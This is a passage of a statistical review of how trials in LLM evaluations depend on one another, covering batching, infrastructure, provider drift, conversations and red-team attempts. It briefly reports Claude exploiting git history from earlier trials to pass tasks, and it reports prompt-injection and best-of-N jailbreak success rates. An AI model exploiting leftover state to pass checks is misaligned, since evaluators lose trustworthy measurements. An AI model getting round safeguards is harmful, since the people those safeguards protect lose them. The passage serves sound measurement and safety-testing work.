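If those 72 items changed independently of one another, the standard deviation between runs would be 2.7 to 4.5 points, depending on how evenly each item's passes and fails were split. Ten runs would then typically span 8 to 14 points. So the largest range Atil and colleagues found out of 80 combinations of model, task and prompting style is not clear evidence of dependence. Applying the test properly would require the run scores and item results for each combination.

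Atil and colleagues also offer the shape of the score distribution as evidence. Independent trials on 100 items should give run scores that are close to normal, while two or more server configurations with different accuracies could produce separate peaks. They ran two models 20 times each on the mathematics questions and rejected normality with a p-value below $10^{-9}$. But the test they used cannot give so small a p-value when it compares 20 scores with a normal distribution that has the same mean and standard deviation. It probably compared them with a standard normal distribution, and any set of accuracies would fail that comparison. The plots look irregular, but 20 values are too few to establish separate peaks.

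### How other users' requests can change an output

When Atil and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on their own hardware without any speed optimisations, its output was deterministic. They suspected that the output of hosted services varies because these services process several users' requests together in batches.

Thinking Machines Lab explained the mechanism in September 2025. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how batch size affects the way the processor divides long sums into blocks, and therefore how it rounds them. If two candidate tokens have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the model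 chooses, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that the calculation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch, but users can't control which batch their request joins. Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines Lab's conclusion that the main cause of the variation is changing server load, which changes the batch size. Only the way the server carries out a token's own sums matters, according to *LLM-42* (2026); the contents of other people's requests don't leak into the answer. In November 2026, *BlockLock* (2026) reported that the lengths of other requests in the batch could still change an output.

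Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, sent 70 prompts five times each to the model Gemma 4 31B, with eight senders working at once. With software that makes the model's sums independent of the batch, all 350 outputs matched those from sending one request at a time. Without that software, the output varied on 58 of the 70 prompts, and the final label (such as "Satisfied" or "Not satisfied") varied on 5. The batch-independent version took 18% longer.

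Batch size can change a model's answers, and whether this makes neighbouring trials correlated depends on whether they repeat the same item. If the trials use different items, a particular batch size may turn one answer from wrong to right and another from right to wrong. These effects would mostly cancel in the run's score, so sharing a batch size should create little correlation. Repeated trials of one item are more likely to be correlated. Suppose the model runs at temperature 0 and gets an item right at half of all batch sizes. Ten trials spread over varying server loads, which change the batch size, could give a fair estimate of 50%, but ten trials at one steady load might all give the same answer and amount to one observation. At higher temperatures, fresh random choices in each trial weaken this correlation.

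Suzuki also sent the same prompts to 14 commercial deployments on two consecutive days and found a similar pattern, though batching may not be the cause. For gemini-3.8-flash, all five labels for a prompt agreed within each day, but one or two labels, depending on the access route, changed overnight. The probability that two outputs differed at all was 0.01 to 0.09 within a day and 0.18 to 0.52 between days. Five repeats on one day would have made this system look more stable than it was.

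### Studies that checked the order of trials

Neither Bjarnason and colleagues nor Atil and colleagues published an autocorrelation plot. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) came closer, comparing how often results agreed between neighbouring and more distant run numbers. It used 14 AI systems with five runs per coding problem. Among problems with both passes and fails, neighbouring runs agreed 49.7% of the time and more distant runs 51.9%. The difference (p = 0.09) is in the opposite direction from what positive dependence would produce.

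That check is weaker than it sounds, because the run numbers were labels within one batch job and did not record when the provider generated each answer. The paper acknowledges that the check couldn't detect drift during the hours the job ran, and recommends that evaluators who want to test independence timestamp their requests or deliberately interleave them.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It measured the autocorrelation of failures in the order the trials ran. Across 19 combinations of agent and experimental condition, the largest lag-1 autocorrelation was 0.055 in absolute value. The largest design effect was 1.148, which would raise the standard error by only 7%, and many of the other design effects were below 1.

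The same experiments show that successive missions can be close to independent even when the results within each mission are strongly dependent. In 18,000 missions, one agent handed its work to a second. When both agents were copies of the same model, they both failed in 90% of the missions in which at least one failed, and their failures had a correlation of 0.916. Counting the two agents' results as separate trials would give a design effect of about 1.9, so the second agent would add almost no information.

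### Resource limits and failures that arrive together

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* described an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out on the command line. Each task runs in a container, a separate software environment with its own share of memory and processing power. Anthropic kept the Claude model, the scaffold and the tasks the same and tried six resource settings, from strict limits at the benchmark's recommended levels to no limits.

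The success rate was 6 points higher without limits than with the strictest ones. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%, but this explains only part of the gain. Raising the limits to three times the recommended level cut the errors to 2.1% without a significant change in the score, because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limits cut the errors by another 1.6 points and raised the score by almost 4 points, since agents could use approaches that needed more memory, such as installing large software packages. In a similar experiment on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten trials each, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points.

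Anthropic changed the settings on purpose, so these differences do not show that trials under one setting depend on each other. But the setting adds an error shared by all the trials if readers take the score as the model's performance under typical conditions. If differences in settings between laboratories give scores a standard deviation of 2 points, and the standard error from the trials is 1.5 points, the combined standard error is 2.5 points. More trials under the same setting would reduce only the 1.5-point error.

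Trials can fail together when their containers compete for one machine's memory, because a few demanding tasks may slow or crash everything else on it. A container that exceeds its own memory limit fails alone. Suppose 500 trials run in groups of 20, the system normally passes 80% of them, and each group has a 5% chance of an overload that makes all its trials fail. The expected pass rate is then 76%, the correlation between trials in a group is 0.17, and the design effect is 4.2. The true standard error is 3.9 percentage points, compared with 1.9 if the same share of trials had failed independently.

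A single run can easily miss this problem. With 25 groups, there is a 28% chance that no overload occurs, leaving nothing for the autocorrelation plot to show. With ten runs, the between-run variance test would usually reveal the problem.

Providers can cause bursts of failures too. The research organisation Epoch AI tested open models through several providers and retried errors up to three times before counting them as failed answers. It encountered rate limits, truncated responses and timeouts. Rate limits are especially likely to affect neighbouring trials, because once an evaluator exceeds one, the provider may reject every request until the limit resets. Epoch AI normally resolves such errors before it publishes a score. Anthropic has also noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, though it hasn't measured the effect formally. It published no autocorrelation plot of the Terminal-Bench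 results.

### Isolating trials from one another

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) advises evaluators to start every trial in a clean environment, because leftover files, cached data and exhausted resources can make failures correlated. It adds that trials are not independent if they fail because of the same limitation in the environment, such as too little memory.

Shared state can also raise scores. In some internal evaluations, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the git history, a record of changes to the code, left by previous trials. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of solving a task from scratch but always succeeds once an earlier solution is available. Its chance of passing rises to 51% on the second trial and 83% on the fifth, and the average over five trials is 61%. This average is too high, and more trials would push it higher, so a wider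 confidence interval would not fix the problem.

Dependence can be much stronger when trials deliberately share a session. *CogArena* (2026) gave AI agents interactive psychology experiments and found that their responses violated the independence assumption more than human participants' responses did. The estimated dependence between trials exceeded 0.3 in 23.5% of the tests on proportions, compared with 1.6% for an agent that acted at random.

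Starting each trial in a fresh container removes old files but not every connection between trials. The containers may still run on the same machine, use the same provider account, or share a download cache. An evaluator who records the machine, account and start time of every trial can group the results by each of these and check whether failures cluster.

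## Deployed models observed over days and months

Providers may replace hardware, update software or change hidden instructions during the months a model is deployed. Researchers and providers have documented and dated sudden changes in performance. The evidence for regular daily or weekly cycles is much weaker, although the most detailed study reported a strong cycle.

### One physics question for three months

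In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) asked GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours from 5 August to 31 October 2025. They kept the prompt and temperature the same and used a snapshot, a dated version of the model that is supposed to stay fixed. The question came from the German Physics Olympiad and listed four statements about two batteries and two bulbs, only one of which was true. The model earned a quarter of a mark for each statement it judged correctly.

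The 6,930 answers had a mean score of 0.632 and a standard deviation of 0.260. Tschisgale and Wulff averaged the ten answers at each time point and used the overall mean for nine time points lost to technical problems, which gave a series of 702 values. They found no linear trend using a regression that allowed for autocorrelation.

They then looked for cycles and found six significant ones, with periods of 7.3 days, 5.5 days, 30.9 hours, 21.0 hours, 9.6 hours and 8.6 hours. They calculated that these cycles account for 20.3% of the variance of the averages and together move the score by up to 0.139 on the scale from 0 to 1.

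Server load could explain such cycles. People use language models more in working hours and on weekdays, and a provider under heavy load might switch to methods that use less computation but give worse answers. If the daily rhythm differs between weekdays and weekends, it can produce cycles of 21 and 28 hours instead of 24. Tschisgale and Wulff interpret two of their peaks this way.

### How a power spectrum relates to autocorrelations

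Tschisgale and Wulff used a power spectrum, which divides the variance of a series among waves of different frequencies. It contains the same information as the autocorrelations. Apart from a scaling factor, the power at frequency $f$, in cycles per time step, is

$$S(f)=c_0\left[1+2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}r_k\cos(2\pi fk)\right].$$

With one average every three hours, a daily rhythm repeats every eight time steps, so the autocorrelations are high at lags 8, 16 and 24 and low at lags 4, 12 and 20. A cosine with the same period is +1 at the high lags and −1 at the low lags, so the products add up to a tall peak in the spectrum at that period. If the averages are independent, the true autocorrelations are all zero, only the 1 in the bracket remains, and the true spectrum is flat. The autocorrelations can also be calculated from the spectrum.

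At frequency zero every cosine equals 1, so with the true autocorrelations the bracketed expression becomes the design effect of a long series. The standard error of the average therefore depends on the spectrum near frequency zero. A daily cycle cancels out over three months of evenly spaced measurements, but it could bias an evaluation that takes one afternoon.

### Does the 20% figure hold up?

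The following checks are not in the paper but use only its published figures. They suggest that most or all of the reported cycle is noise.

Tschisgale and Wulff shuffled the series 1,000 times and set each frequency's significance threshold at the level that 5% of the shuffled series exceeded. They analysed 88 frequencies, so independent answers would produce four or five false alarms on average, and six or more over a quarter of the time. The tallest peak is not exceptional either, because independent answers would produce one at least as tall somewhere in the spectrum a little under half the time.

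Noise alone would also give about the same share of variance. The method applies a Hann window, which spreads each wave's power over neighbouring frequencies, so in a series of independent averages each frequency gets about 1.7% of the variance and the shares add up to about 150%. A frequency needs roughly 3% to pass the threshold, so any six that pass must add up to at least about 18%, close to the published 20.3%. Independent answers would have a "periodic" share of about 15% on average.

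A third check uses the variance of the averages. If the answers are independent, averages of ten should have a variance of

$$\frac{0.260^2}{10}=0.0068.$$

The published powers of the six peaks sum to 0.00139. If that is 20.3% of the variance, the actual variance is 0.0069. A real periodic share of 20% would have raised the variance to about 0.0083, because the variation over time would add to the random variation between answers.

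After adjusting for the nine filled-in points, the variance is 2.8% higher than independence predicts, with a standard error of about 5%. This corresponds to a design effect of about 1.03 for the ten answers at each time, with a 95% interval of 0.92 to 1.13. A 20% periodic part is therefore unlikely, but a weaker time effect is still possible, and the model's expected score could vary over time with a standard deviation of about 0.03.

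The periods do not fit the explanation well either. A daily rhythm that changes with the day of the week repeats every seven days, so each of its waves must complete a whole number of cycles in a week. The six reported waves complete 0.96, 1.28, 5.44, 8.00, 17.60 and 19.52 cycles. The first and fourth fit, and the second could be power that leaked from the first. The other three are roughly midway between whole numbers. Tschisgale and Wulff attribute these mismatches to the limited frequency resolution, but for each of the three, the analysis included frequencies closer to a whole number, none of which passed the threshold. They also link the 9.6-hour peak to expected periods of 9.2 and 10.6 hours, but their formula gives 11.2 and 12.9 hours.

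The data and code are public, so anyone can run a full check. They could record the tallest peak in each shuffled series' spectrum, whatever its frequency, and use those values to set a single threshold for the whole spectrum. An autocorrelation plot would also help if it included lag 8 for the daily rhythm and lag 56 for the weekly one, which R's default plot would miss because it would stop at lag 28. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a reply or a replication.

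### Other evidence on time of day

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested a much wider range of questions in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, which compared ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as chatbots with the same models accessed through an API. In 50,173 timestamped calls between March and May 2026, the hour of the day explained less than 0.11% of the variance in individual answers, and the day of the week explained less than 0.04%.

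The 20% that Tschisgale and Wulff reported is a share of the variance in averages of ten answers, which vary much less than single answers. It would be about 2% of the variance in single answers. Wang and colleagues found nothing near that size, though the comparison is rough because their data covered many questions.

A further experiment compared three ChatGPT accounts, because a provider might serve some accounts differently. Each account answered the same 200 items three times, and the accounts scored 93.9%, 90.7% and 93.8%. The difference was not significant (p = 0.08), but the significance test counted differences in item difficulty as noise even though every account had the same items, so it could have missed a real difference.

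*Agents of Discovery* (Diefenbacher, Hallin and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment that covered five days, including a weekend. Each day, a GPT-4.1 agent made 16 attempts to find signs of a new particle in simulated particle-collision data. Responses came faster at the weekend, presumably because fewer people were using the service, but average performance stayed roughly stable. This is weak evidence that load doesn't affect performance, because a comparison of two days with so few attempts has 80% power only if their averages differ by at least one standard deviation of single attempts.

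Anthropic has remarked informally that coding agents' pass rates vary with the time of day, and it suspects the cause is that response times change with traffic and incidents. A slow response can make an agent run out of time even if the model's answers are as good as ever. The remark is therefore compatible with the company's statement, in a report on faults in 2025, that it never reduces model quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Slow responses would not affect results on a single physics question with no time limit.

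### Updates under an unchanged name

Long-running studies have found clearer changes, but at irregular dates. In *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026) gave four GPT models the same task over 18 months, which was to predict the bandgap (an electronic property) of chemical compounds. Each model's largest departure from its own average error was 9% for GPT-4, 13% for a fine-tuned model, 19% for GPT-3.5 and 43% for GPT-4o.

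Venugopal and colleagues attribute the 43% departure to a change on 20 November 2024 at GPT-4o's endpoint, the address that receives requests for the model. The other figures are harder to interpret because the largest departure grows with the number of measurements even if nothing changes, and they do not report how large a departure random variation in the answers alone would cause.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) measured how often endpoints change. Some APIs return the log probabilities of the tokens that the model might choose next. The researchers sent the letter "x", asked for one output token and recorded these log probabilities. The values vary from call to call, partly because of other requests in the batch and partly because successive requests can reach different processors, so the researchers used a permutation test to compare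 averages from different times. In laboratory trials, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

They monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. For six of the providers, the rate of detected changes ranged from 0.8 per endpoint per year at Chutes to 2.2 at Fireworks. If changes come at random about once a year, a one-day evaluation has a 0.3% chance of including one, and a three-month study like Tschisgale and Wulff's has about a 21% chance. Two evaluations a year apart would probably test different versions of the service. Many of the changes may have little effect on scores, because the method can detect tiny ones.

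Hourly monitoring of this kind would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $332 for repeatedly running a 100-question test. But only 23% of the endpoints available through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return the log probabilities it needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the output text. The method finds prompts on the border between different outputs, where a tiny change in the model can greatly alter how often each output appears.

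### Faults with known dates

In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* described three faults that had degraded its Claude models. From 5 August, a routing error sent 0.8% of requests for Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August increased the share of misrouted requests, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September. The second fault sometimes made models produce improbable tokens, such as Thai characters in an English answer. The third could drop the most probable token, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

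Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, notes that Anthropic had reported faults that affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours. Anthropic has not said how much any of these faults lowered pass rates, so estimating their effect on an autocorrelation plot requires assumptions.

Suppose an evaluator uses Tschisgale and Wulff's schedule, with ten trials every three hours and 702 time points, and the system normally passes 80% of trials. If a fault affects a share $w$ of the time points and lowers the pass rate by $\delta$ during them, the autocorrelation at short lags is approximately

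$$\frac{w(1-w)\,\delta^2}{\text{variance of the ten-trial averages}}.$$

The table applies this to faults like Anthropic's and to a permanent change. The last column compares the pass rate during the fault with the rate at other times. The second and third rows exaggerate the routing error by keeping it at its worst level for six days.

| Assumed change | Time points affected | Drop in pass rate (points) | Autocorrelation at lag 1 | Drop ÷ its standard error |
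|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% of requests fail, for 24 days | 192 | 0.6 | under 0.001 | 0.6 |
| 16% of requests lose 20 points, for 6 days | 48 | 3.2 | 0.004 | 1.6 |
| 16% of requests fail, for 6 days | 48 | 12.8 | 0.06 | 5.8 |
| All requests lose 20 points, for 56.5 hours | 19 | 20 | 0.06 | 5.6 |
| All requests lose 5 points, from halfway on | 351 | 5 | 0.03 | 5.0 |

The constant band for 702 averages is ±0.074, so the bar at lag 1 would usually stay inside it in every row. After a 56.5-hour fault, the bars would fall on average in a straight line from 0.06 to zero at about lag 19. After the permanent change, the first 28 bars would be nearly level on average, at a little over 0.03. In a real plot, random variation of about 0.04 in each bar would hide much of these patterns.

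A direct comparison of the two periods easily detects the last three changes, but the evaluator has to know the dates. Providers usually publish these only after fixing a fault, if at all. The first two changes are too small for either method to detect, which is consistent with Anthropic's explanation that it had relied too heavily on "noisy evaluations".

Anthropic also describes its routing as "sticky", meaning that after a request reached the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. This could make trials strongly dependent. Suppose that all 500 trials of an evaluation went to whichever server received the first, that 16% of evaluations started on a wrong server, and that a wrong server lowered the pass rate from 80% to 60%. The design effect would be 16, and the true standard error would be four times the usual one. No plot of a single evaluation would show this,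 because all of its trials would run on the same server.

Later incidents involved the software around a model. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints about its coding agent to three changes:

- From 4 March to 7 April, the agent's default reasoning effort was medium instead of high.
- From 26 March to 10 April, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour.
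- From 16 to 20 April, an added instruction to write less made its coding worse.

These changes did not affect Anthropic's API, so an evaluator who tested the models there would have seen no change. The instruction to write less had passed several weeks of internal testing, and a problem emerged only when one evaluation in a broader set showed a 3% drop. If that means a fall from 80% to 77%, detecting it with 80% power would take about 2,900 independent trials of each version, or fewer if the evaluator compared the versions item by item.

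*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its coding agent Codex and found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline. Evaluations on each type of hardware showed slightly worse performance on some older machines, which OpenAI then removed. A separate bug that could make the agent switch languages mid-sentence affected less than 0.25% of sessions. Someone outside OpenAI could not have grouped results by machine, because users do not normally learn which machine handled a request.

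### Drift within and between evaluations

If the pass rate changes during an evaluation, comparing results across days or hours can reveal the change, as in the earlier four-day example. A change between two evaluations cannot be detected from either one alone, because it shifts every trial in the second evaluation by a similar amount. The shift becomes part of that evaluation's average, so a standard error calculated from a single run cannot account for it.

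Suppose an evaluator tests a system twice, six months apart, with 500 independent trials each time and a pass rate near 80%. The usual standard error of the difference between the two pass rates is 2.5 percentage points. If updates and faults also make the true pass rate vary from date to date with a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference has a standard deviation of 4.9 points even when there is no long-term trend. Running ten times as many trials on each date would reduce this only to 4.3 points. Estimating the date-to-date standard deviation requires evaluations on several dates.

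Tschisgale and Wulff recommend spreading measurements evenly over at least a full week, ideally with hourly sampling. Their evidence for cycles is too weak to justify that much effort, but spreading trials over several days is still useful because a short fault then affects only some of the results, and the evaluator may notice it. A short evaluation is better for describing the system on a particular date because the system is less likely to change during it.

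The problem is easier to handle in a comparison of two systems. Wang and colleagues prepared each item in every system they were comparing, then submitted it to all of them within seconds. A slow network or an overloaded evaluation machine then affects both sides of the comparison at about the same time. A fault at one provider still affects only that provider's model, so finding out whether a difference lasts requires repeating the comparison on other dates.

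## Conversations and repeated red-team attempts

Earlier turns in a conversation can affect later ones, and a person testing a system's safeguards usually decides what to try next after seeing what just failed. This dependence arises even if the system and its servers never change.

### Turn-by-turn measurements of 202 conversations

In *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, Schessl (2026) measured this dependence in 202 conversations between people and four AI systems (ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude). The conversations contain 11,639 turn pairs, each a user's message and the system's response. They range from 5 to 507 pairs, with a median of 35. Only four people took part, all German speakers, and one supplied 79% of the pairs.

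Schessl calculated 66 metrics, such as how much the meaning of the text changed from one turn to the next. A language model labelled each response for three properties, including whether it was manipulative. Schessl then looked for metrics that correlate with the labels.

The metrics' lag-1 autocorrelations, estimated within each conversation and then averaged, ranged from −0.393 to 0.922. Much of this range comes from how each metric is built. A running total includes every earlier turn, so neighbouring values are nearly equal. The lowest autocorrelation comes from a metric that records changes between successive values. Neighbouring changes share a value that is added in one and subtracted in the other, as in Zięba's example of successive differences. A high or low autocorrelation in a metric may therefore reveal little about the AI system.

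The labels were also autocorrelated, with medians of 0.35, 0.31 and 0.16. Some of this autocorrelation may come from the labelling method, because the language model labelled turns in batches of 30 and was given its last five rows of labels from the previous batch.

### Bartlett's correction for two series

The usual test for a correlation between a metric and a label treats every turn as independent. Bartlett's 1935 correction allows for autocorrelation in both series.

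Scale the metric and the label to have mean 0 and variance 1, and call them $u_t$ and $v_t$. Their estimated correlation is then roughly the average of the products $u_tv_t$. If the two series are unrelated to each other, products $k$ places apart have a correlation equal to the metric's autocorrelation at lag $k$ times the label's. The design effect for an average of correlated results therefore applies, with this product in place of $\rho_k$. If the lag-1 autocorrelations are $a$ and $b$ and both decay geometrically, the product at lag $k$ is $(ab)^k$, and the effective sample size is

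$$n_{\text{eff}}=n\,\frac{1-ab}{1+ab}.$$

If either series is independent, $ab$ is zero and the test needs no correction, however persistent the other series is.

Schessl gives an example with 200 turns, a metric with $a=0.8$ and a label with $b=0.33$. The product is 0.264, so

$$n_{\text{eff}}=200\times\frac{0.736}{1.264}\approx116.$$

A correlation of 0.15 between the two has a p-value of 0.034 by the usual test and 0.11 after the correction.

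This formula applies only to a correlation between two series. For the average of the metric over the same 200 turns, the design effect is $1.8/0.2=9$ and the effective sample size is 22. An evaluator who used the two-series formula for an average score per turn would greatly overstate the precision of that average.

### Why 30 of 65 associations failed

Schessl ran 113 tests, each pairing one metric with one label. By the usual test, 65 associations were significant after an adjustment for the number of tests. Of these, 35 remained significant under both Bartlett's formula and a bootstrap that repeatedly drew whole conversations at random. The other 30 (46%) failed at least one of these checks.

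The bootstrap, which allows for differences between conversations as well as autocorrelation, caused all of these failures. Despite the paper's title, all 65 associations would have passed with Bartlett's correction for autocorrelation alone, because each test still had thousands of effective turns.

The most persistent metric had a correlation of 0.186 with the manipulation label over 11,395 turn pairs. Bartlett's formula gives an effective sample size of 6,260, which still puts the correlation about 15 standard errors from zero, but the bootstrap gave a p-value of 0.059. If the bootstrap correlations are roughly normal, this implies a standard error about ten times the one that assumes independence, making the data equivalent to only about 100 independent turn pairs. The correlation within conversations was only 0.024, because most of the association came from some conversations having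 both high values of the metric and many manipulative responses.

The 46% is not the share of false findings, because a real association can also fail a test with less power. The figure also depends on which data are included. Some metrics are undefined at the start of conversations, and keeping the values the software filled in there lowers the share to 36%. Leaving out one person at a time, under a slightly different version of the procedure, gives shares between 43% and 68%.

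In a separate analysis, Schessl checked whether findings from 152 conversations held up in another 36. Of the 35 associations that had passed the correction, 10 replicated, compared with 2 of the 21 that had passed only the usual test. This favours the correction, but Schessl does not give a significance level for the difference because the tests share conversations and metrics.

An association can survive the correction without being meaningful. One metric, computed over a moving window of 20 turns, had a correlation of −0.127 with the manipulation label, but the correlation was 0.008 once the window had filled. The metric behaved differently while the window was filling, and manipulative responses were also less common in those early turns. Resampling whole conversations does not remove this pattern because it recurs at the same point in each conversation.

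### Simulations with no true association

Schessl also simulated metrics and labels that were unrelated to each other, using the same conversation lengths as in the real data. There were 60 combinations of autocorrelation and label type, with 5,000 simulated datasets for each. A 5% test gave these results:

| Test | Highest false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Usual test, at least one series independent | 5.7% |
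| Usual test, both series dependent | 70.6% |
| Bartlett's formula alone | 52.0% |
| Bootstrap of whole conversations alone | 6.3% |
| Bartlett's formula and bootstrap both required | 6.2% |

The 70.6% comes from an extreme case in which the autocorrelations were 0.95 and 0.97. With a label autocorrelation of 0.35, which is closest to the real labels, the usual test's highest rate was 20%.

Bartlett's formula does badly partly because short conversations give autocorrelation estimates that are too low. A true autocorrelation of 0.95 was estimated at 0.78 on average, and independent labels were estimated at about −0.035 instead of 0. Short pass-or-fail series show the same downward shift. Because the simulated conversations all had the same expected values, the simulations measure only the harm from autocorrelation and leave out the differences between conversations that probably mattered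 in the real data.

### Dialogue collections where little changed

Schessl repeated the analysis on three public datasets of human conversations, labeled for features such as emotion or whether an utterance is a question. The correction removed none of 23 significant associations in DailyDialog, none of 11 in MELD and one of 19 (5.3%) in Switchboard.

Bartlett's formula predicts little change here, because the labels had autocorrelations near or below zero. Each collection also had more than a thousand conversations. The results are good evidence that dependence between turns doesn't always change which findings are significant.

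Even when the findings stay the same, the usual intervals can be too narrow. In a fourth collection, of counselling demonstrations, Schessl compared resampling single utterances with resampling whole recordings. Resampling whole recordings widened the intervals for 24 correlations by a median factor of 1.7, equivalent to losing about two thirds of the data. Intervals for simple measures of each utterance widened by factors of 1.3 to 1.9, although these measures had almost no lag-1 autocorrelation. A flat autocorrelation plot within conversations is therefore not enough to justify treating turns as independent. Evaluators who score individual turns should cluster standard errors by conversation.

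### Which red-team attempts can be independent

Red-teaming means trying to make an AI system misbehave. Evaluators often summarize the results as an attack success rate, but the attempts can be related in several ways.

If an evaluator sends the same prompt many times, using a new session and the same settings each time, the attempts can be independent given the prompt. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks for AI agents, states this condition for interpreting its results from eight attempts per task. Shared files or stored answers would still make the attempts dependent.

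Attempts within one conversation are not independent, even conditional on the prompt, because earlier replies stay in the input for later attempts. The evaluator can treat the whole conversation as one trial and record, for example, whether the system misbehaved within ten turns.

A tester who adapts to earlier results also creates dependence between attempts, even when each one starts in a fresh session and the system remembers nothing. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, therefore counts an adaptive series of attempts as one trial with a fixed budget. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* similarly measures evidence by the number of independent replications of a whole procedure. Its limits on what testing can establish assume roughly independent trials, and it calls adaptive testing for rare harms the most important open question about those limits.

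After a tester finds a prompt that works, an evaluator can measure how reliably it works by repeating it in fresh sessions. The measured success rate should exclude the original success, because that success is why the evaluator chose the prompt.

Large competitions can have far fewer independent observations than attempts. Dziemian (2026) describes one in which 464 testers made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models, or about 586 per tester. If two attempts by the same tester had a correlation of 0.01, the design effect would be about 6.9, and higher if some testers made many more attempts than others.

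### Plotting repeated attempts

An evaluator should calculate autocorrelations separately for each prompt or tester, using that series' own average, and then average them across series at each lag, as in the joint test for several series. Joining the series end to end would pair the last attempt on one prompt with the first on the next and make differences between prompts look like dependence over time.

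Suppose an evaluator makes ten fresh attempts with each of 100 prompts. Half the prompts succeed 20% of the time and the other half never succeed. Given the prompt, all attempts are independent. But if two attempts share an unknown success rate, *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) shows that their covariance is the variance of that rate. With an average rate of 10% and a standard deviation of 10 points, their correlation is

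$$\frac{0.1^2}{0.1\times0.9}=0.11.$$

In the joined series, the bars would on average fall from 0.10 at lag 1 to 0.01 at lag 9. The first four would typically lie outside the constant band of ±0.062, even though no attempt affected any other.

If each prompt is treated as a separate series, about 55 of the prompts would have no successes and therefore no defined autocorrelation. For the remaining 45, the average lag-1 autocorrelation should be close to −0.1 because the series are so short. The evaluator should therefore compare it with the average after shuffling results within each prompt, not with zero.

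Even though the average is flat, the usual standard error is not correct for every purpose. The joined series has a success rate of 10% and a usual standard error of 0.95 percentage points. If the 100 prompts represent a wider population, the design effect is $1+9\times0.11=2$ and the standard error rises to 1.34 points.

Stopping at the first success makes the plot useless. Each successful series is then a run of fails followed by one pass, so its lag-1 autocorrelation is exactly $-1/(n(n-1))$, which is close to zero for all but the shortest series. Stopping early also distorts averages. If every prompt has a 10% chance of success per attempt, averaging the per-prompt success rates gives about 26%, because a prompt that succeeds on the first attempt counts as 100%. Dividing all successes by all attempts gives about 10%, but when prompts differ, this gives more weight to the difficult ones.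 Making the same number of attempts with each prompt avoids both problems.

### The chance of at least one success

A real attacker can try again, so many evaluations report the share of prompts that succeed at least once in $k$ attempts. If the attempts are independent and each has probability $p$, the chance is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

The evaluator must apply this formula to each prompt before averaging. In the example with 100 prompts, the correct share for ten attempts is

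$$\tfrac12\left(1-0.8^{10}\right)+\tfrac12\times0=45\%.$$

Using the pooled success rate of 10% instead gives

$$1-0.9^{10}=65\%.$$

The pooled rate overestimates the share of prompts that succeed at least once because it spreads the successes evenly over all the prompts. Many successes are repeats on prompts that have already succeeded, so they do not raise the share.

Correlated attempts on equally difficult prompts could produce the same shortfall. For example, if a temporary server setting affected all ten attempts on a prompt, the results could look like a lasting difference between prompts. Repeating the attempts on another day would help separate the two explanations, because lasting differences would reappear on the same prompts.

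Published figures show a similar shortfall. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test of attacks that hide instructions in material an AI system reads. The attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. If instead 63% of the targets had a 7.5% chance per attempt and the rest were never vulnerable, the three rates would be 4.7%, 34% and 63%. These are very close to the reported figures, but the fit does not rule out dependence between attempts.

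VentureBeat reports a larger gap for the later Claude Opus 4.6. In one setting without additional safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the cumulative rate would have reached 78.6% by the eighth attempt.

If an evaluator has made $n$ attempts with a prompt and $c$ succeeded, there is an unbiased estimate for any $k$ up to $n$. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) uses this formula, which comes from research on coding tests:

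$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts can be estimated as the chance that a random selection of $k$ of the recorded attempts includes a success. With two successes in ten attempts and $k=5$, this estimate is 78%. Putting the observed success rate of 20% into the formula $1-(1-p)^k$ gives 67%, and that method gives estimates that are too low on average.

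Evaluators need a statistical model to predict the result of more attempts than they made. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assumed that attempts are independent given the request and that success probabilities across requests follow a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. They used 100 attempts on each of 159 harmful requests to predict the share of requests that would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. Their predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 when they used each request's observed rate directly.

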